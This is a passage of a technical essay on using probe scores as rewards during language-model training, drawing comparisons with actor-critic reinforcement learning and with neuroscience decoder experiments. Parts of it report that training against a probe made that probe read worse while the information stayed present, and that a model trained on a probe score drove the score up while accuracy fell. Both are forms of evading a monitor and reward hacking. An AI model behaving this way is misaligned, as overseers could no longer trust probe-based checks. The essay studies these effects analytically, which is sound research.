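Imitation training with a single probe as the penalty produced a weak version of the outcome in which only the score changes. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 in the model trained without a penalty. A refitted probe reached 0.973, so the information was still there. The share of toxic responses was only three points lower than without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered all scores while mostly preserving their order, so that a lower threshold restores accuracy. But AUROC depends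 only on order, so a change of threshold can't explain why the refitted probe's AUROC was higher. If the difference is real, the refitted probe must have used a somewhat different direction.

The classifier's run matches none of the outcomes because it had no reward readout. But it does show that a concept can become harder to read after training on text alone, so a probe that fails after reward training did not necessarily fail because it supplied the reward.

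In the same study, ten toxicity probes, each fitted to a different set of 500 examples, all detected toxicity, even though their average cosine with one another was only 0.25. If many directions carry the same information, it may make more sense to ask what the whole group means than what any one of them means. The reward, though, depends on the particular direction the developers happened to fit.

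### Readable before use

In the outcome where later layers acquire a new use for a direction, the direction starts out carrying information that no part of the network uses. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) gives evidence that such directions are common, at least early in training. The study followed six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, through eight points in their original training on text. It did not involve a reward readout.

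At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe to detect the correct answer in four kinds of simple task, then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random pushes. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000 of 143,000. Pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. It clearly helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that benefit had disappeared by step 16,000.

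The model's answers improved much later than the probes did. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output's preference for the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The activations along the probe's direction became as much as 57 times larger, with almost no matching growth in the effect of pushing the activations along that direction.

The paper's subtitle is that representations "become readable before they become causal", but most of the directions it found were readable and never became causal. About two of the 48 combinations would pass the threshold by chance. In the two largest models, a random push typically had a larger effect than the biggest one found anywhere in the study, so the study could have missed a modest use of the direction. A smaller replication on another model family, OLMo-2, had similar results and was rated "weak" under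 Xun's own rules.

A different measurement gives a different order. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, asked how strongly the model's prediction loss depends on the directions that probes use. At each position they took the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which is the vector **g** from the earlier definition of conflict with its sign reversed. They then computed the share of its squared length that lies within a concept's directions:

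π = Σ|Uᵀ**g**|² / Σ|**g**|²

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and the sums run over positions in the text. If a concept takes up *k* of the *d* dimensions, a random set of directions would get an average share of *k*/*d*. Wang and colleagues measured how far the actual share exceeds *k*/*d*, then subtracted the same excess for a probe fitted to arbitrary labels.

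They applied this to 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech, in two Pythia models. For 11 concepts in one model and 9 in the other, the loss's dependence on the concept's direction first peaked before the concept's readability rose most steeply. The later layers were apparently responding to these directions while the concepts were still becoming readable.

The two studies used different methods and chose different concepts, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Xun pushed along a single direction and measured the effect on one answer, while Wang and colleagues measured the effect of tiny changes, often across several directions, on ordinary text. A concept can account for a disproportionate share of the gradient and still have little effect when someone pushes along its direction.

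Neither study can show what reward training does, since neither had a reward readout. Xun's result means that a developer who fits a probe with near-perfect accuracy may well have found a component that the internal consumers barely read, so the starting point of a new use is plausible. Wang and colleagues' result is a reason to test for this rather than assume it.

### When actor and critic share a network

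Long before anyone used probes as rewards, reinforcement learning had networks with two components that read the same hidden state. In *actor-critic* methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Training then favours actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The actor and critic are often small output stages on one shared network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the features the actor needs to choose actions are related but not identical to those the critic needs to predict reward.

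In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) used simulated robots to test three arrangements of an actor and a critic, which closely parallel the three ways of connecting a readout. The actor and critic had separate transformers, shared one that both could change, or shared one that only the actor could change because the critic's gradient stopped before reaching it. Performance collapsed when both gradients reached the shared transformer. Stopping the critic's gradient worked about as well as using separate transformers.

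Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflict between the two gradients. Their evidence is that the gradients grew to extreme sizes in the shared arrangement and stayed stable in the others. This is consistent with conflict, but measuring conflict would require comparing the directions of the two gradients at the same hidden state.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what the actor and the critic each need. The researchers trained agents on 16 video games, with the actor and critic either sharing one network or using separate ones, and estimated the information in the hidden states. The table shows how that information changed when the networks were separate.

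| Information in the hidden state about | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which level of the game this is | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent just took | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line can act well knowing only whether the present part is defective, but to predict its total reward, it needs to know how many parts are still to come. A hidden state that holds only what the agent needs for one of these tasks is therefore not enough for the other.

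From this they argue that a shared hidden state generally cannot be optimal for both. The argument depends on a strict definition of "optimal", which requires the hidden state to use as few distinct values as possible. A large enough network could hold both kinds of information side by side, as in the made-up example where the later layers read h₁ and the score depends partly on h₂. In practice, however, agents with separate networks outperformed agents with a shared network and four times as many parameters.

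The actor's information about reward rose by 37% even though the critic could no longer change the actor's network. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the situations the agent encountered in the games. The critic's predictions affected which actions training favoured, and this led the agent into situations that held more information about future reward. The actor's network extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. The style changes in the Countdown project have a similar explanation. An outside user of a hidden state can change what the state carries by changing what the network encounters or writes, without sending the network any gradient.

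A critic, unlike a frozen reward readout, keeps learning from the rewards that actually arrive, so its success depends on the shared network continuing to supply useful information. The network in turn depends on the critic for sensible updates. The two come close to meeting Millikan's cooperation condition but can still interfere with each other, so cooperation doesn't guarantee that two users of a hidden state need the same thing from it. None of the four outcomes fits these experiments well, because the experiments didn't track the meaning of any one direction, and because a critic's gradient improves its predictions instead of raising its score.

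Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, brought the two lines of work together. They used a linear probe on a language model's own hidden states as the critic. A program still checked the model's answers to problems in mathematics, code and four other subjects, and the probe predicted how likely the model was to succeed on each problem. Training used the difference between the actual reward *R* and the prediction *b*:

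*A* = *R* − *b*

If the prediction *b* does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from, then E[*b* ∇log π] = 0, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. But a prediction read from an answer's hidden states does depend on that answer, so Choi and colleagues had the model write two independent answers to each problem and used the hidden states from each to make the prediction for the other. A version that took the prediction from the same answer scored 40.7 on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 50.1 for the full method, although it also sampled only one answer per problem.

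This is close to a use that Yeung and Ramaswamy had proposed but not tested. Raising the prediction earns the network no reward. The probe was also refitted on the model's latest answers throughout training. The probe's accuracy stayed stable while the model improved, and the finished Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for a strong standard method.

This experiment comes closest, among those in which a probe read the network during training, to both users continuing to track the same thing, the chance of success. But the probe changed at every update, so stable accuracy doesn't show that any one direction kept its role. The probe may have followed the information as it moved from one direction to another.

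## What happened when brains were rewarded through a decoder

Years before the language-model experiments described above, neuroscientists ran similar experiments on living brains. They recorded activity from part of a brain and fit a *decoder*, a program that predicts something from that activity, much as a probe does from a hidden state. They then rewarded the person or animal according to the decoder's output, while the rest of the brain kept using the same activity. Two kinds of experiment work this way, and they differ in what earns the reward.

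| | Reward readout on a network | Decoded neurofeedback | Brain-computer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside program reads | Hidden state | Activity in visual cortex | Activity in motor cortex |
| What it predicts | Whether a claim is true | Which stimulus a person is seeing | Where a monkey intends to move a cursor |
| What earns reward | A high score | A high score | Getting the cursor to a target |
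| Who else uses the activity | Later layers | Areas involved in seeing and fear | Pathways that move the arm |

### Paying for a feared pattern

Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, tested whether people could lose a fear without facing the thing they feared. They showed volunteers red and green stripes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each person, they fitted a decoder that used activity in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, to tell which colour the person was seeing. The decoders were right 72.1% of the time on average. The researchers then taught the volunteers to fear both colours by pairing 5 of every 13 presentations with an uncomfortable electric shock. Of the 24 people who enrolled, six showed no measurable fear and one was too anxious to finish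 this stage, which left 17.

On each of the next three days of training, these 17 people looked at grey stripes and tried, by any mental strategy they liked, to make a disc on the screen grow. A bigger disc earned them more money. Its size depended on how likely the decoder rated it that their brain activity matched the target, one of the two colours, but nobody told them this. The average estimate was 50.2% on the first day, which is chance, then 58.9% and 57.2%. The standard deviation of each person's estimates averaged 45.1 percentage points, and the maximum for an average near 50% is about 50 points, so the decoder must have rated most attempts as either a very good match or a very poor one.

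The next day, the researchers gave four shocks without warning to revive the fear, then showed the colours again. Over the first two presentations, people sweated less in response to the target colour than to the control colour (*p* = 0.018). The amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, also responded less to the target (*p* = 0.042). The average difference in sweating was 2.63/√17, or about 0.64, times the standard deviation of that difference across people.

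Payment is a more likely explanation for the difference in fear between the target and control colours than repeated exposure without shocks, which can reduce fear on its own. The decoder chose between the two colours, so a low score for the target was a high score for the control. Over the three days, the target's score averaged about 55% and the control's about 45%. If the scores reflected real patterns, both patterns occurred often without shocks, but only the target pattern earned much money.

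The sample was small, and the experimenter knew which colour was the target. Later work dealt with the second problem. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five sessions. Each person had phobias of at least two animals and earned rewards for brain activity that matched one of them. The staff who assessed the amygdala's response did not know which animal was the target. The response fell for the target animal but not for the control animal. This supports the earlier result, but the sample was again small, and a weaker amygdala response doesn't guarantee that a person feels less afraid. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* therefore lists approach behaviour, people's own ratings of fear and effects four weeks later among the outcomes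 to study.

### Did the pattern still stand for the same colour?

Koizumi and colleagues found that V1 and V2 responded about equally strongly to the two colours, before and after the payments. The visual cortex probably still registered the target colour as before, while areas further along produced a weaker fear response to it. Koizumi and colleagues suggest that the payments weakened the link between the visual pattern and the amygdala. However, an average response can stay the same while the pattern behind it changes. A stricter test would apply the old decoder and a newly fitted one to people's brain responses to the coloured stripes after training.

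If the visual response did stay the same, a producer-based theory says the pattern represented the target colour throughout. A consumer-based theory could say that the pattern used to mean "a shock is coming" to the fear system and then lost that meaning. But it is simpler to say that people stopped treating the colour as a sign of danger, just as someone who gets over a fear of dogs can still recognise a dog. Other brain areas, such as those that let a person name the colour, also still rely on the pattern to indicate the colour. So a change in one use doesn't by itself show a change in content.

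The training sessions are harder to interpret. The screen showed only grey stripes, so if the target pattern meant "red stripes are here", it was false every time people were paid for producing it. The high activation for "Sydney is the capital" is false in the same way. But people didn't seem to respond to the pattern as they would to the sight of red stripes. They reported no strategies involving colour, and 62.5% of their guesses about the target colour were right, which is not reliably better than chance. They also didn't sweat more when the decoder's estimate was higher.

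Koizumi and colleagues then looked for other brain areas whose activity predicted the decoder's estimate. Many visual areas did so when people saw real coloured stripes. During the paid sessions, few areas outside V1 and V2 did, mainly the caudate nucleus, which helps the brain learn from reward. The decoder apparently gave the same label to two different brain states, one of which had much less effect on the rest of the brain. This is close to the outcome in which only the score rises. But people later feared the real colour less, so the two states presumably shared something that affected the fear system.

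### Monkeys and a shuffled decoder

A *brain-computer interface* lets a person or animal control a device through brain activity. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to one of eight targets with such an interface, and gave them juice for each hit. Electrodes in the motor cortex recorded 85 to 91 *units*, where a unit is the activity at one electrode.

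The decoder worked in two steps. Let **u** be the activity of all the units at one moment. A matrix F reduces **u** to ten numbers that capture how the units tend to rise and fall together, and a matrix D turns those ten numbers into a push on the cursor:

push = D F **u**

The patterns that these ten numbers can describe form what Sadtler and colleagues call the *intrinsic manifold*. Partway through a session, they changed the decoder in one of two ways:

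- A *within-manifold* change shuffled the ten numbers, so the push became D P F **u**, where P is the shuffle. The monkey could regain control by using its existing patterns for different targets.
- An *outside-manifold* change shuffled the units before the first step, so the push became D F Q **u**. The monkey now had to make its units rise and fall together in new ways.

The monkeys regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 analysed sessions) but improved much less after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). Sadtler and colleagues had made sure both kinds of change disrupted control about equally at first. When they restored the original decoder, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after a within-manifold change, as expected if they had learned something, but not after an outside-manifold change. The limit seems to apply mainly to quick learning. Carnegie Mellon University's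 *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes later work in which new patterns of neural activity appeared after extended practice and allowed a monkey to do the task.

Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, studied how the monkeys learned in 48 sessions with within-manifold changes, including sessions with a third monkey. The monkeys mostly kept the same set of activity patterns and reassigned them to different movements, rather than producing new patterns suited to the new decoder or varying their activity more along some dimensions and less along others. In one session, a monkey hit every target with the original decoder, taking 0.88 seconds per hit on average. Just after the change, it hit 18% of targets and took 3.73 seconds per hit. After learning, it hit every target again but still took 1.88 seconds. Reassignment predicts incomplete recovery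 because the old patterns can't move the cursor as effectively through the new decoder.

In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the study, Galgali and Mante point out that the monkeys might have produced new patterns if they had tried harder. They consider this less likely because, of the many ways to reassign the old patterns, the monkeys used those that gave the most accurate cursor movements.

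Suppose a pattern moved the cursor left through the old decoder but moves it right through the new one. At first, the monkey still produces the pattern when aiming left, and misses. Within an hour or two, it can learn to produce the pattern when aiming right instead. If the pattern works as an instruction to the cursor, it then means "move right" on a consumer-based theory that gives weight to recent success.

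However, the decoder in this experiment is more like a network's later layers than like a reward readout. Its output is an action, and the monkey gets juice only if that action moves the cursor to the right target, so no single pattern of neural activity earns juice for every target. With a reward readout, a high activation earns reward whether or not the claim is true. The monkey studies therefore show how a state's use can change when its consumer changes, but not what happens when a score itself becomes the goal.

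### Activity that doesn't move the muscles

The monkeys' hands hardly moved while they controlled the cursor, even though the decoder was reading motor cortex, possibly because some patterns of activity there do not drive the muscles. Suppose the drive to a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If the rates change from 10 and 10 to 15 and 5, the sum is still 20, so the muscle does nothing new. But the difference between the rates rises from 0 to 10, and other neurons could use that difference. Neuroscientists call such a change *muscle-null*. It is the biological counterpart of a change in the unread component of a hidden state.

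Kaufman and colleagues proposed that this is how monkeys prepare to reach without starting too soon. Lebedev (2017) explains in *Cortical activity in the null space* that they recorded from motor and premotor cortex while monkeys could see a target but had to wait for a signal to move. Previously, the standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity that stays below the threshold for moving. Lebedev objects that the new proposal appears to contradict some earlier findings.

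The brain may also use a gate. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes a circuit in the brainstem that blocks eye movements until it is time to make them. The same pattern can then have no effect at one moment and cause a movement at the next, so whether a component is read may depend on the situation. Researchers who steer a network along a direction and find no effect should try several kinds of input before concluding that the later layers ignore it.

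Two consumers can also share a group of neurons without interfering with each other. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* reports that individual neurons carry signals for both arms. Its results are consistent with each arm's muscles responding to a different combination of those neurons, so that activity for one arm would not drive the other arm's muscles.

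In the earlier worked example, training could raise the unread number h₂ without disturbing the later layers. Brains may have less of this freedom. *Constraints on neural redundancy* examined neural activity that did not affect the cursor through the current decoder. It found that activity recorded with a different decoder predicted the distribution of this unread activity well. The unread activity apparently kept its usual relationship to the rest of the brain's recorded activity instead of varying freely.

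### What carries over to networks

Brains get no gradient through the decoder. A person sees a disc and a monkey sees a cursor, but neither has access to the decoder's weights. This resembles the stopped-gradient setup, except that brain activity varies from one attempt to the next even in the same situation, so reward can favour the variations that score well. When a network's weights are fixed, its hidden state normally varies only with the text.

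A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Let the activity be **m** + **e**, where **m** is its average and **e** is a random variation with mean zero and covariance matrix C. The decoder pays **v** · (**m** + **e**). If learning shifts **m** in proportion to the payment times **e**, the average shift is proportional to

E[(**v** · (**m** + **e**)) **e**] = C**v**

If the activity varies equally and independently in every dimension, C**v** points along **v**. The brain then gets the same average push as a network trained with gradients passed through the readout, but without using any derivative of the score. The brain could even learn to raise the score along an unread component.

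The same formula may partly explain why monkeys had difficulty with outside-manifold changes. Suppose two units always rise and fall by the same amount. A decoder that rewards the first unit's activity will raise both, but one that rewards the first minus the second will not push their activity in either direction, because the difference never varies. Real units don't move together this exactly, and no one has shown that monkeys learn by this rule.

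Gradients passed through the readout can push a network's activity along **v** even if that activity has never varied in that direction. The limits seen in the monkeys are therefore a poor guide to networks trained this way, and may be more relevant to networks that learn only from sampled outputs.

Researchers can also refit a decoder while the brain is learning. Koizumi and colleagues kept their decoder fixed throughout the paid sessions, while Sadtler and colleagues recalibrated theirs each day before changing it. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* lists co-adaptive learning, in which the decoder and the brain adjust to each other, among the main approaches. Like refitting a reward readout, co-adaptive learning comes closer to meeting Millikan's cooperation condition, but researchers can't tell from the decoder's accuracy whether any one pattern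 kept its role.

People and monkeys also have other goals. A person needs visual cortex to see, and a monkey needs motor cortex to move its arms, so a change that damaged those abilities would quickly cause problems. Three days of payments raised the average score in Koizumi and colleagues' experiment by less than 9 percentage points. By contrast, Yeung and Ramaswamy's language model was trained only to raise the probe's score, and that score rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell.

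Koizumi and colleagues think the payments reduced fear because money is pleasant and people came to associate it with the rewarded brain pattern. A language model in training doesn't usually receive its reward as an input that it could associate with anything, so this loss of fear may have no counterpart in a network.
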